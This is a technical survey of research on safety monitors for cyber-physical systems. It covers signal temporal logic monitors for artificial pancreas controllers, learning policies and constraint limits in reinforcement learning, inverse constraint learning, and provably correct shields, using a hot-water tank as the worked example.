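A longer journal version by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, prints the third term as 1/(r + e^(−2r)), which moves the minimum to about 0.27. It also compares the method with TeLEx, an earlier program for fitting STL limits, on 50 runs of one simulated patient. The new method took 0.02 seconds, compared with 21.79 for TeLEx, and its monitor had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.60.

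### Simulated nights with a broken controller

Zhou and colleagues used two combinations of controller and simulator:

- OpenAPS, an open-source controller that real patients use, with the Glucosym simulator, which models 10 actual adults with type 1 diabetes
- a basal-bolus controller, which gives a constant background dose plus extra insulin for meals, with 10 virtual patients from the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for pre-clinical testing

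Each run simulates about 12 hours in five-minute steps, representing a night after dinner with no further meals or exercise. Each run also includes one temporary fault in the controller, which may set a value to zero, freeze it, push it to its maximum or minimum, or add an error to it. There were 882 runs per patient, or 8,820 per simulator. About 34% of the Glucosym runs and 39% of the UVA-Padova runs led to a hazard. In the Glucosym runs, the hazard occurred on average about three hours after the fault.

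They compared the fitted rules with these monitors:

- **Medical guidelines:** an alarm if glucose leaves the range from 70 to 180, changes too fast, or stays unusually high or low for more than 25 minutes.
- **Physiological model:** an alarm if a model of the patient's metabolism predicts that the next reading will be outside the range.
- **Unfitted rules:** the same 12 rules without learned limits.
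- **Learned classifiers:** a decision tree, a simple neural network that looks at one moment, and an LSTM, a neural network that looks at the last 30 minutes. These are the data-only methods.

The results from 2021 are below. "False" is the share of harmless moments with an alarm, and "missed" is the share of hazardous moments without one. An alarm counts as correct if a hazard follows within a set time.

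| Monitor | F1 (Glucosym) | False | Missed | F1 (UVA-Padova) | False | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical guidelines | 0.73 | 2% | 32% | 0.41 | 99% | 0% |
| Physiological model | 0.73 | 2% | 33% | 0.96 | 1% | <1% |
| Unfitted rules | 0.84 | 1% | 21% | 0.87 | 5% | <1% |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 8% | <1% | 0.62 | 20% | <1% |
| Simple neural network | 0.86 | 5% | 3% | 0.67 | 1% | 45% |
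| LSTM | 0.88 | 4% | 1% | 0.94 | 1% | 3% |
| Fitted rules | 0.97 | <1% | <1% | 0.98 | <1% | 2% |

The fitted rules have the best F1 score in both simulators. The abstract's "up to 1.4 times increase" compares them with the guideline monitor on UVA-Padova, where the F1 score rises by 141%, from 0.41 to 0.98. The guideline monitor scores so low because it raises an alarm at almost every moment. In the journal version, the same monitor has a false alarm rate of only 7% and an F1 score of 0.75, so most of the gain disappears. That version allows abnormal glucose to last 30 minutes instead of 25, but this change seems too small to explain the difference.

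Comparison with the strongest competitors is a better test. The gain over the LSTM is 0.09 in one simulator and 0.04 in the other, and the gain over the physiological model on UVA-Padova is 0.02.

False alarms look more serious when measured per night. The fitted rules raised at least one false alarm on 10% to 12% of the nights without a hazard. The decision tree did so on 56% of those nights in Glucosym and nearly all of them in UVA-Padova.

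### How much the fitted numbers matter

Unlike the robot experiments, this study also tests the same rules without fitted numbers. Fitting the numbers raised the F1 score from 0.84 to 0.97 in one simulator and from 0.87 to 0.98 in the other. On Glucosym, it cut the share of hazards missed from 21% to less than 1%.

It's less clear what the unfitted monitor used in place of the limits. In a related paper, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, the rules have no limits on insulin on board, and the rules-only monitor scores just 0.73 and 0.56 in the same two simulators. If the unfitted 2021 monitor also left the limits out, the comparison shows that a limit on insulin on board is useful, but not that a fitted limit is better than a doctor's estimate.

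Comparing personal limits with limits fitted to a whole group of patients comes closer to answering that question. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues reported this comparison for three patients. The group limits missed 21% to 28% of hazards, compared with at most 2% for the personal limits. In the journal version, the F1 scores are 0.89 for group limits and 0.96 for personal ones.

The monitor also works better when its limits are fitted to runs with injected faults. The journal version reports an F1 score of 0.96 with 2% of hazards missed when the limits were fitted to faulty runs, compared with 0.83 and 27% when they were fitted to fault-free runs. A working controller seldom gets close to the limits, so its traces contain little information about where to set them.

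### The "4.7 times" figure

The abstract of the journal version reports an increase in F1 score of up to 4.7 times. This figure comes from a second case study, which is about driving. The templates Zhou and colleagues added for OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, specify when accelerating or braking is unsafe given the distance to the car in front.

The baseline monitor raises an alarm only if the car would brake at 3 m/s² or more for at least a second. It missed 90% of the hazards and had an F1 score of 0.17. The fitted rules scored 0.97, and an LSTM without any expert rules scored 0.99 in the same test.

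Fitting made a larger difference in driving than in diabetes. The unfitted driving rules scored 0.66 and raised false alarms at 29% of harmless moments, compared with less than 1% after fitting.

### Warning time and prevention

An early alarm is especially valuable here because insulin acts slowly. In the 2021 tests, the fitted rules gave about two hours' warning on average. The guideline and physiological monitors gave at least 1.6 hours less. The learned classifiers gave about 40 minutes more, but their warning times varied widely and they had more false alarms. Ahmed (2019), in *Synthesis of a Context-Aware Safety Monitor for an Artificial Pancreas System*, reported a similar tradeoff for the group's first version, which raised 175 false alarms compared with a baseline's 649 but gave 33 minutes less warning.

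Zhou and colleagues then let four of the monitors correct the controller, so these monitors acted as shields. All four used the same simple response, stopping insulin if the hazard was too much of it and giving a fixed maximum dose if the hazard was too little.

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted rules | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Simple neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
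| Physiological model | 4.3% | 123 |

The decision tree warned earliest, but its false alarms triggered many unnecessary corrections, which caused 227 new hazards. The physiological model predicted only one step ahead and usually warned too late.

The fitted rules detected almost every hazard but prevented only about half. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to the pump, which can stop delivering insulin but can't remove insulin already in the body or deliver sugar. The fixed response is also crude.

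A later system, *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), responds more carefully. One neural network predicts glucose levels. If it predicts a dangerous level, a path-planning algorithm from robotics looks for a safe route back to the target range, and a second network turns that route into insulin doses. Expert rules constrain every stage. Training penalises the first network for predicting implausibly fast changes in glucose, the planner rejects routes that break safety limits, and training penalises the second network for doses that contradict STL rules about the right correction.

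KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of hazards in simulation, compared with 50.9% for a purely rule-based method and 52.7% for a purely data-driven one. Rules that detect a dangerous dose well evidently don't provide enough information to set the size of the replacement dose.

### Learned monitors under noise and attack

An expert's rules can also guide a neural network during training. For each training example, the hybrid method checks whether the controller's action breaks any rules. It then adds a penalty of w·|y − v| to the usual training loss, where y is the network's prediction, v is 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and w sets how much the rules count. The network's predictions can still conflict with the rules if the evidence in the data is strong enough.

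In their 2022 tests, Zhou and colleagues compared networks with and without this penalty. These are the F1 scores on clean data:

| Monitor | Glucosym | UVA-Padova |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules only | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Simple network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Simple network with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rules help the weaker network but make the stronger one, the LSTM, perform worse. The paper's conclusion that the rules improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy therefore doesn't hold for the LSTM.

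The researchers then added random noise to the sensor readings. They also used a standard attack that shifts each reading and command slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. In one example, a barely visible change switched the verdict from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with almost 100% confidence.

Training the networks with rules reduced the share of verdicts that flipped by up to 22% on average under noise and up to 54% under attack. The plain LSTM was the most fragile, and noise on Glucosym lowered its F1 score by 37%.

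A low share of flipped verdicts shows only that a monitor is consistent, since a monitor that always output "safe" would never flip. The F1 scores under noise and attack are better evidence, and they were also higher for the networks trained with rules.

The test leaves out the monitor with fitted rules, which had the best results on clean data. How that monitor would behave under noise is hard to predict. It has no gradients for an attacker to exploit, but many of its rules depend on whether glucose is rising or falling, and a small error in the readings can make a rise look like a fall, or the reverse.

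A bad limit from an expert can make a network trained with the hybrid approach perform worse than one trained on data alone. In the journal version's driving study, the penalty lowered the LSTM's F1 score from 0.99 to 0.95 and the simple network's from 0.93 to 0.88. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drops to the unfitted rules, which describe the driving situations poorly.

### Rules about uncertain predictions

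The Virginia rules apply to the current situation. Another approach is to predict the patient's glucose and check whether the prediction breaks a rule, but a single predicted curve doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a version of STL for uncertain signals.

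The LSTM predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes. It does this 30 times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. The spread of the predictions gives a 95% interval for glucose at each step. The monitor then calculates robustness for both ends of the interval to get a worst case and a best case.

For the rule "glucose always stays above 70 mg/dL", the robustness at each step is glucose minus 70. A predicted interval of 60 to 80 at one step gives a robustness between −10 and +10, and an interval of 40 to 65 at a later step gives one between −30 and −5. "Always" takes the minimum of the lower bounds and the minimum of the upper bounds, so the result is −30 to −5. Even in the best case, glucose falls 5 mg/dL below the limit. If the result had been −10 to +10, the prediction would not have shown whether the rule would hold.

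The researchers tested this monitor on 30 virtual patients and compared it with one that checks only the average prediction:

| Patients | Warning, average only (min) | Warning, interval (min) | F1, average only | F1, interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 1.2 | 23.0 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 9.2 | 23.1 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Children | 10.6 | 18.7 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Using the interval gave earlier warnings in all three groups, as expected of a monitor that reacts to the worst case. It also lowered the F1 score for adolescents. Their glucose varies more, which Dong and colleagues suggest makes it harder to predict.

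The controller can also use the same numbers to adjust the dose. If the worst-case glucose is below 50 mg/dL, it stops the background insulin. It gives 80% of the usual rate if the worst case is between 50 and 70, 120% if it is between 180 and 250, and 150% if it is above 250. If the monitor predicts both low and high glucose, the response to low glucose takes priority. All of these limits follow medical guidelines, so only the predictions depend on the data.

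Over seven simulated days, the share of time with blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 90.9% to 96.3% for adults, from 80.9% to 85.2% for adolescents and from 63.6% to 74.8% for children. These gains were statistically significant. The number of hazards fell in every group, but the drop was significant only for adults. Children still spent 19% of the time below 70 mg/dL, so the improved controller would not be acceptable for them.

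"Always above 70" is also stricter than doctors usually are, since even a brief dip breaks it. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for the total time a condition holds. Its rules for an artificial pancreas require glucose to be below 70 for less than 4% of the time (about 58 minutes a day), above 180 for less than 25%, and in range for at least 70%. A monitor can sometimes decide early whether such a rule holds, for instance once too little time remains to reach the limit. In 100 simulated runs, deciding early saved an average of 17.5% of the simulation time.

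*SENTIL* (2026) aims for speed. It checks a probabilistic version of STL in less than a millisecond and reports tests on medical devices and vehicles. Speed is rarely a problem for an insulin pump, which has five minutes between decisions, and the 2021 monitor with fitted rules needed only about a quarter of a millisecond.

### From simulated patients to real ones

The high scores of the fitted rules depend on test conditions easier than real life. The simulated patients sleep through the night without eating or exercising. The sensor readings are correct, because Zhou and colleagues assume that other software catches sensor faults. Each run has a single temporary fault, and the test runs use the same virtual patients and kinds of fault as the runs that set the limits. A real patient's response to insulin also changes over time, which the 2021 paper gives as a reason accurate patient models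 are hard to build.

Zhou and colleagues tested the rules against a simulated attacker who knows them and tampers with the controller only when no rule applies. They report that these attacks caused no hazards. This suggests that, in the simulator, the 12 templates leave few dangerous gaps, though the attacks followed simple patterns and a more inventive attacker might find a dangerous gap.

The journal version also uses records from a clinical trial in which 168 patients used a commercial artificial pancreas for six months. On these data, the fitted rules had an F1 score of 0.86 and the hybrid networks scored 0.85. The rules had scored 0.96 and 0.97 in the simulators. The monitors predicted 99.5% of the episodes of severely low or high glucose. This is good evidence that the rules recognise danger in real patients, but the records can't show whether a correction would have helped, because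 they contain only the glucose levels that followed the doses the pump gave. Zhou and colleagues say they could not test KnowSafe's corrections on real patients because of the risk.

Personal limits are hard to set for real patients. The best ones came from faulty runs of each simulated patient, and nobody can give a real patient dangerous doses to find the limits. The journal version proposes building a simulated copy of the patient from medical measurements, or using fault-free records. The first option depends on how accurate the copy is. As for the second, limits from fault-free runs missed 27% of the hazards in the simulator.

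## Learning a policy and its safety limits together

Zhou and colleagues fitted their insulin limits to runs of an existing controller. Fitting a limit while still training the policy is circular. Training needs the limit, but the most useful traces for fitting it come close to the boundary, and it takes a reasonably good policy to produce many of those. Yifru and Baheri therefore alternate between training the policy and fitting the limit. An expert writes a template in parametric STL. A program picks values for the free parameters and trains a policy under them, the expert labels some of the policy's runs as safe or unsafe, and the program revises the values.

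The policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy to earn more reward.

### Two nested searches

Every template in the study has the form "always not ψ", where ψ describes an unsafe situation, such as being closer than d to a hazard. The outer search looks for the parameter values p that best separate the labelled traces, by minimising

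f(p) = ½ · (share of safe traces that break the rule + share of unsafe traces that satisfy it)

Averaging the two shares keeps the larger group from dominating, which matters because later policies produce mostly safe traces. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of f from the values tried so far and then tries the p with the greatest expected improvement.

The inner search looks for the best policy π under the current limits:

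maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

J_R is the expected total reward in an episode, J_C is the expected number of time steps at which the agent breaks the current rule, and b is the number of violations allowed. Yifru and Baheri set b to 0.

Their formula nests the second problem inside the first, but their algorithm alternates between the two. It fits p to the existing labels, trains a policy, adds 50 newly labelled runs and fits p again. The policy influences the limits only through those new runs.

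### A penalty that adjusts itself

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number and have no way to handle a side condition. The Lagrangian method combines the two:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − b)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for each violation. During training, the program updates it by λ ← λ + η · (J_C(π) − b), where η is a small step size. λ rises while the agent exceeds its allowance b and falls while the agent stays below it. If b = 0, λ can never fall, because the number of violations can't be negative.

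Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 30 with 10 violations, and a detour earns 20 with none. At λ = 0.5, the shortcut is worth 30 − 5 = 25, so the agent takes it. The violations raise λ, and once it passes 1, the detour is worth more.

How large λ must be depends on the problem. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) prove a bound for a related method that rewards the agent for satisfying a temporal rule. If the policies that score best on the rule score more than ε higher than all others, a λ above (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)) is large enough to make the agent choose one of them. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, any λ above 1,000 is enough. In practice ε is usually unknown, so they tune λ by hand. They also warn that agents often ignore a rule if the signal for satisfying it comes only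 after a long, precise sequence of actions. Yifru and Baheri avoid this problem because their rules can be checked at every time step.

A penalty gives weaker protection than a shield, because the agent can still break the rule and take the penalty. The penalty also increases only after violations, so the agent has to behave unsafely to learn. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) distinguishes methods that produce a safe policy by the end of training from methods that enforce safety throughout. Yifru and Baheri's method aims for the first, and they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

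### One round with a guessed distance

This example shows one round for the rule "always stay more than d from the hazard", with invented numbers and a true d of 0.50 metres. The expert starts with 10 safe traces, which never come closer than 0.62 metres, and 10 unsafe ones, which all come within 0.35 metres. Any d between 0.35 and 0.62 metres separates the two sets, and the program picks 0.40.

Shorter routes earn more reward, so the agent learns to pass the hazard as closely as the rule allows. The expert labels ten of its runs:

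| Closest approach (m) | Label |
| --- | --- |
| 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48 | unsafe |
| 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 | safe |

There are now 13 safe and 17 unsafe traces. All seven new unsafe traces satisfy the rule with d = 0.40, so f(0.40) = ½ · (0/13 + 7/17) = 0.21. Any d between 0.48 and 0.52 brings f back to 0. The program picks 0.50 and trains a new policy. One round has narrowed the range of possible d from 27 centimetres to 4, because the agent's runs clustered near the true limit.

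The stopping test can detect limits that are too loose but not ones that are too strict, because the algorithm stops once the share of safe runs is high enough. If the program had started with d = 0.60, an agent that obeyed the rule would have stayed more than 0.60 away, and the expert would have labelled every run safe. The algorithm would then have stopped with a limit 10 centimetres too strict.

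### Recovered limits in three simulated tasks

Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three tasks:

- **Circle:** a small robot earns the most by driving fast around the edge of a circle, but must not cross a boundary on either side.
- **Goal:** the same robot drives to a series of goals among eight round hazards. The template gives the hazards' radius, 0.4, and the program has to find their centres.
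- **Half-cheetah:** a simulated two-dimensional animal earns reward for running forward but must stay below a speed limit.

The loop stopped when 90% of the new runs were safe, or 75% in the goal task. Each label count below is the 20 starting traces plus 50 per round, using the average number of rounds.

| Task | Free parameters | Rounds | Labels | True limits | Recovered limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
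| Circle | 2 | 9 | 470 | −1.20 and 1.00 | −0.93 and 1.06 |
| Goal | 16 | 17 | 870 | eight centres | off by 0.03 to 0.60 |
| Half-cheetah | 1 | 6 | 320 | 3.21 | 3.35 |

The errors for the goal task are the distances between the published true and recovered centres. The largest, 0.60, exceeds the radius, so that recovered circle doesn't contain the centre of the real hazard.

The next table compares the resulting agent with one trained without limits and one trained with the true limits. Each cell gives the return, followed by the number of violations per episode, averaged over three training runs.

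| Task | No limits | True limits | Learned limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 111.3 / 390.3 | 54.9 / 1.4 | 57.0 / 8.4 |
| Goal | 28.2 / 48.8 | 11.5 / 4.9 | 16.5 / 24.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,371 / 957.6 | 2,676 / 1.7 | 2,115 / 0.6 |

The learned limits prevent most violations in the circle and half-cheetah tasks. In the goal task they prevent only half, and the agent commits five times as many as the one with the true limits. Its higher return doesn't show that it learned a better policy, since driving through hazards is often quicker. Yifru and Baheri's claim that their method "closely mirrors" the ideal case therefore doesn't fit the goal task. None of the violation averages in their table is zero, although they write that violations reached zero in two of the three tasks.

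The article doesn't make clear whether these are violations of the true limits or the learned ones. If they are violations of the learned limits, the half-cheetah's 0.6 may be too favourable, because its learned speed limit is too high.

### Inferring limits from safe behaviour alone

Yifru and Baheri need a template and some unsafe traces. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can do without the template, and in its basic form without unsafe traces as well. It starts from demonstrations by an expert who behaved safely and looks for a constraint that explains why the expert passed up reward. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe a standard version that also alternates between two searches. For a single task, and without the averaging over earlier rounds, it works like this:

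- inner: find the policy π with the highest J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ
- outer: find the constraint c with the highest J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

Here r is the known reward, π_E is the expert's policy, δ is a small allowance, and J(π, c) is the total cost that π incurs under c. The outer search assigns a high cost to states that the learner visits and the expert avoids. These states take the place of traces labelled unsafe.

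Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, tested constraint learning with and without a template. They recovered the value of a template's one free parameter from a single demonstration, using the mathematical conditions that an optimal trajectory must satisfy. They compared their method with ICSDICE, an existing inverse method, which received the same template in two of the tasks along with extra traces from worse policies.

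| Robot | True value | Zhang and colleagues | ICSDICE with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.048 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| Half-cheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Blocked ant | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

For the last two robots, the parameter is the lowest position the robot may reach. The ICSDICE value would let the ant go almost a full unit too far, so a correct template evidently doesn't ensure a correct limit.

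Zhang and colleagues train a neural network, without a template, to score how unsafe each state is. To get unsafe examples without accidents, they learn a model of how the robot moves, change the expert's actions slightly inside the model, and keep the altered runs that would have earned more reward than the expert's. If the expert was optimal and the model is accurate, these runs must break the constraint, because otherwise the expert would have chosen them.

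This worked better than ICSDICE. On a task with the blocked ant, the resulting policy broke the true constraint at 15 of 1,000 time steps, compared with 82 for ICSDICE. The network learned from 50,000 recorded steps of expert behaviour, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 from worse policies. The template version needed only one trajectory, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how safely a policy behaves under its limits.

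In four mazes, the overlap between the predicted and the true unsafe area (the area in both, divided by the area in either) averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as unsafe for every method, so the overlap shows how well each method finds the shape of the unsafe area, but not its size.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns a readable temporal rule without a template. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas, and keeps short ones that accept every demonstration and reject the learner's earlier runs. In one task, the true rule was to visit a red, a green and a blue region in that order, coming within 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 of them. From 20 demonstrations, the algorithm learned distances of 0.061, 0.049 and 0.041. But its formula had the wrong structure, and 18.5% of the runs that obeyed the learned rule broke the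 true one. This is a good argument for templates, because an expert could easily have written the order of the visits but would have struggled to supply the distances.

The learned rules in the published examples did better on average, with 7.8% of runs breaking the true rule. These figures count only runs that obeyed the learned rule. When Cho and colleagues counted all runs and moved a peg-insertion task to steeply tilted holes, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule, though mostly by small amounts. They blame this partly on the Lagrangian penalty, which lets the agent accept violations in exchange for more reward.

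### What safe demonstrations leave open

Zhang and colleagues can recover a limit from one trajectory only if the trajectory touches it. If the limit is c(x, u) ≤ 0, for state x and action u, then every time step t of an optimal trajectory has a multiplier λₜ for which λₜ · c(xₜ, uₜ) = 0. The multiplier can be positive only where c is 0, that is, where the robot is at the limit. If the reward is elsewhere and the robot turns around long before it reaches a wall, every multiplier is 0. The trajectory then shows that the positions it visits are allowed, but the wall could be anywhere beyond them.

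This may have happened with the ant. The method requires every demonstrated position to satisfy the recovered limit, which was −2.05, so the ant can't have gone below −2.05 and would have stayed almost a full unit from the true limit of −3.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to a demonstration that was further from optimal than the others.

Labelled traces can have the same gap. In Yifru and Baheri's half-cheetah task, the recovered speed limit of 3.35 is above the true limit of 3.21, but it classified every test trace correctly, so the test set can't have contained a trace with a top speed between the two. In the circle task, the recovered left boundary of −0.93 is too strict. An agent that obeys it never enters the ground between −0.93 and −1.20, so its traces can't show that this ground is safe.

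Qadri and colleagues identify a limit on what safe demonstrations can reveal, even when there are many. A car driving straight at a wall at 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s each second, needs 10 metres to stop. A safe driver is never closer than that at this speed, so the demonstrations look the same whether the rule forbids hitting the wall or forbids every state from which a crash is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the second, larger set of forbidden states.

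They also tested this on a simulated car that steers around a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations. For the same obstacle, the learned unsafe region was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one. A limit learned from the sluggish car would make the agile one needlessly cautious. In the braking example, a car with brakes twice as strong needs only 5 metres to stop, but the old limit would still keep it 10 metres away.

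The expert can settle the question by labeling traces that enter the disputed region according to whether harm occurred. Yifru and Baheri's agent produces such traces during training, and Zhou and colleagues got them by injecting faults.

Wrong assumptions about the demonstrators' motives are another source of error. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that earlier work on learning constraints assumes a single type of expert with a fully known reward. If some drivers avoid a road because they dislike it, a method that does not account for this preference may infer that the road is forbidden.

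### Wrong labels and missing variables

Yifru and Baheri had a program label the traces according to the true rule, so their experiments contain no wrong labels. In the distance example, if the expert wrongly labels the run at 0.43 metres as safe, a d between 0.48 and 0.52 still gives the lowest f, 0.036, so the mistake does no harm. But if the expert wrongly labels the run at 0.52 metres as unsafe, any d between 0.52 and 0.55 gives f = 0, so the limit becomes too strict and nothing in the fit indicates a problem.

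Wrong labels also affect when the loop stops. If the expert labels more than a tenth of the safe runs as unsafe, the share of runs labeled safe will rarely reach 90%, and the loop may continue long after the limits are good enough. If the expert labels unsafe runs as safe, the loop can stop too early.

A missing variable is harder to fix. Suppose the safe distance depends on speed, so that passing slowly at 0.4 metres is safe and passing fast at 0.6 metres is unsafe. A template that only includes distance can't classify both correctly, whatever the value of d. More labels won't bring f down to 0, but an engineer who looks at the misclassified traces may notice that the errors depend on speed.

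A search over formulas can help if the missing variable is among its inputs. In *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2023) used an evolutionary algorithm to find STL rules while training a policy in small grid worlds. Cho and colleagues gave every method in their comparison features related to the true rule, so their search started with the right variables.

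The missing variable is hardest to notice when the agent always drives at about the same speed. A single d then fits every trace, f reaches 0, and the loop stops with a limit that is right only for that speed. An agent later retrained to drive faster under the same rule can obey the limit and still pass too close to the hazard.

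## Shields that come with a proof

To be sure in advance that an agent will never break a safety rule, an engineer needs a model of what can happen after each action and a proof that the agent will always have a safe action left. Two methods, published in 2018 and 2019, build a shield with such a proof. One computes the shield from a complete rule and a coarse model of the environment. The other uses templates with unknown coefficients, along with equations that describe how the controlled system moves. Much of the later work deals with what happens when the model is wrong.

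### The rule and the model for a water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, explain their method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A reinforcement learning agent opens and closes the inflow valve. Its goal is to save heating energy, and it has to discover how energy use depends on the water level. The expert's rule has no free parameters:

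- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
- G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

This is linear temporal logic, which is related to STL but older. Time moves in steps, here of one second. G means "always", as in STL, and X means "at the next step". The first two lines forbid an empty tank and an overflow. The other two require the valve to stay in a new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

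The expert also writes down how fast water can flow in and out. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second if the valve is open, and none if it is closed. The level therefore changes by between 0 and +2 litres per second with the valve open, and by between −1 and 0 with it closed.

Alshiekh and colleagues call such a model an abstraction. It contains no probabilities and leaves out heating, which is irrelevant to the rule. It must allow everything the real tank can do, though it may also allow things the tank never does.

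### Solving the game

A program combines the rule and the model into a two-player game. Each second, the environment picks a water level that the model allows, and the controller then picks a valve position. The environment wins if the rule is ever broken. Although a real tank is not an opponent, a controller that can win against the worst possible sequence of flows is also safe under every other sequence.

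Each state of the tank game combines the water level with the valve's position and recent history. The game has 602 states, including one error state and one special state that matters later.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by several of the method's inventors, describe how to find the states from which the controller can win:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as dangerous.
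2. Also mark every state from which the environment can force the game into a dangerous state, whatever the controller does.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new. The unmarked states are the winning ones.

For overflow, the published flow rates give the following limits in whole litres:

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Levels from which the tank can overflow |
| --- | --- |
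| 0 | 100 and above |
| 1 | 98 and above |
| 2 | 96 and above |
| 3 | 94 and above |

Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 95 litres with the valve closed is still a winning state, because the controller can leave it closed. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, during which 3 litres may drain, so the shield forbids closing it until the level reaches 4 litres.

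The expert's rule does not contain the numbers 93 and 4. They play the same role as the fitted thresholds in the earlier cases, but the program derives them from the model without using traces.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, the shield will still block some harmless actions, because the model allows for 2.

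The method works only if the game is small enough to solve. Könighofer and colleagues report that current tools can handle billions of states, partly by dropping features that don't affect safety, but that real applications may need far more states.

### Before or after the learner's choice

Before the learner chooses an action, the shield can give it a list of the safe ones. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, and several common algorithms now have versions that do.

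It can also act afterwards and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. This works with almost any learner, including a finished policy, but raises the question of what the learner should conclude from a reward for an action it didn't choose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers:

- Punish the unsafe choice. The agent learns that the choice is bad without ever carrying it out, though its final policy may still contain unsafe choices.
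- Credit the unsafe choice with the reward that the replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to avoid unsafe choices, because they always turn into safe ones.

In either case, the shield has to stay on after training. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. This keeps the replacement closer to the agent's first choice and lets the agent learn about several actions in one step.

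Alshiekh and colleagues tested five tasks:

| Task | Rule | Time to build shield | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations |
| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
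| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | not reported | no violations, same score |
| Water tank | as above | under 1 s | best policy found sooner |

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it ranked three actions and was not penalized for unsafe ones, so the shield's feedback can determine what the learner finds.

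The absence of violations follows from the proof, because the model was exact in both grid worlds and the researchers built the simulated tank to match their own description. The experiments show that an agent can still learn well with a shield, but they don't test how hard it is to write a correct model for a real machine.

### What happens when the inflow bound is wrong

The proof for the tank assumes that

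- the real flows always stay within the model's bounds;
- the shield reads the water level correctly;
- the tank starts in a winning state;
- the valve carries out the command it receives.

Suppose the expert has the inflow wrong and an open valve can deliver 3 litres per second. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, which the shield permits, while nobody is drawing water:

| Seconds after opening | Highest level in the model | Actual level |
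| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93 | 93 |
| 1 | 95 | 96 |
| 2 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 | 99 | 102 |

The tank overflows in the third second. Closing the valve early would prevent this but break the rule about wear, so once the valve is open at 93 litres, the agent has to break one part of the rule or another. With the correct bound of 3, the same calculation would have ruled out opening the valve above 90 litres.

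The shield's behaviour after the first second is also a problem. The model excludes a rise from 93 to 96. When the environment does something the model excludes, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call the "paradise state", and the controller counts as having won from then on. This makes sense for the proof, which covers only environments that fit the model. But every action is acceptable in the paradise state, so the shield as published stops blocking anything once the expert's model turns out to be wrong. An engineer would want an alarm and a fallback at that point.

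Errors in the other direction do much less harm. If the expert had written 5 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 84 litres. That would be needlessly strict, but the proof would still hold. An expert who is unsure about a bound should therefore choose a wider one.

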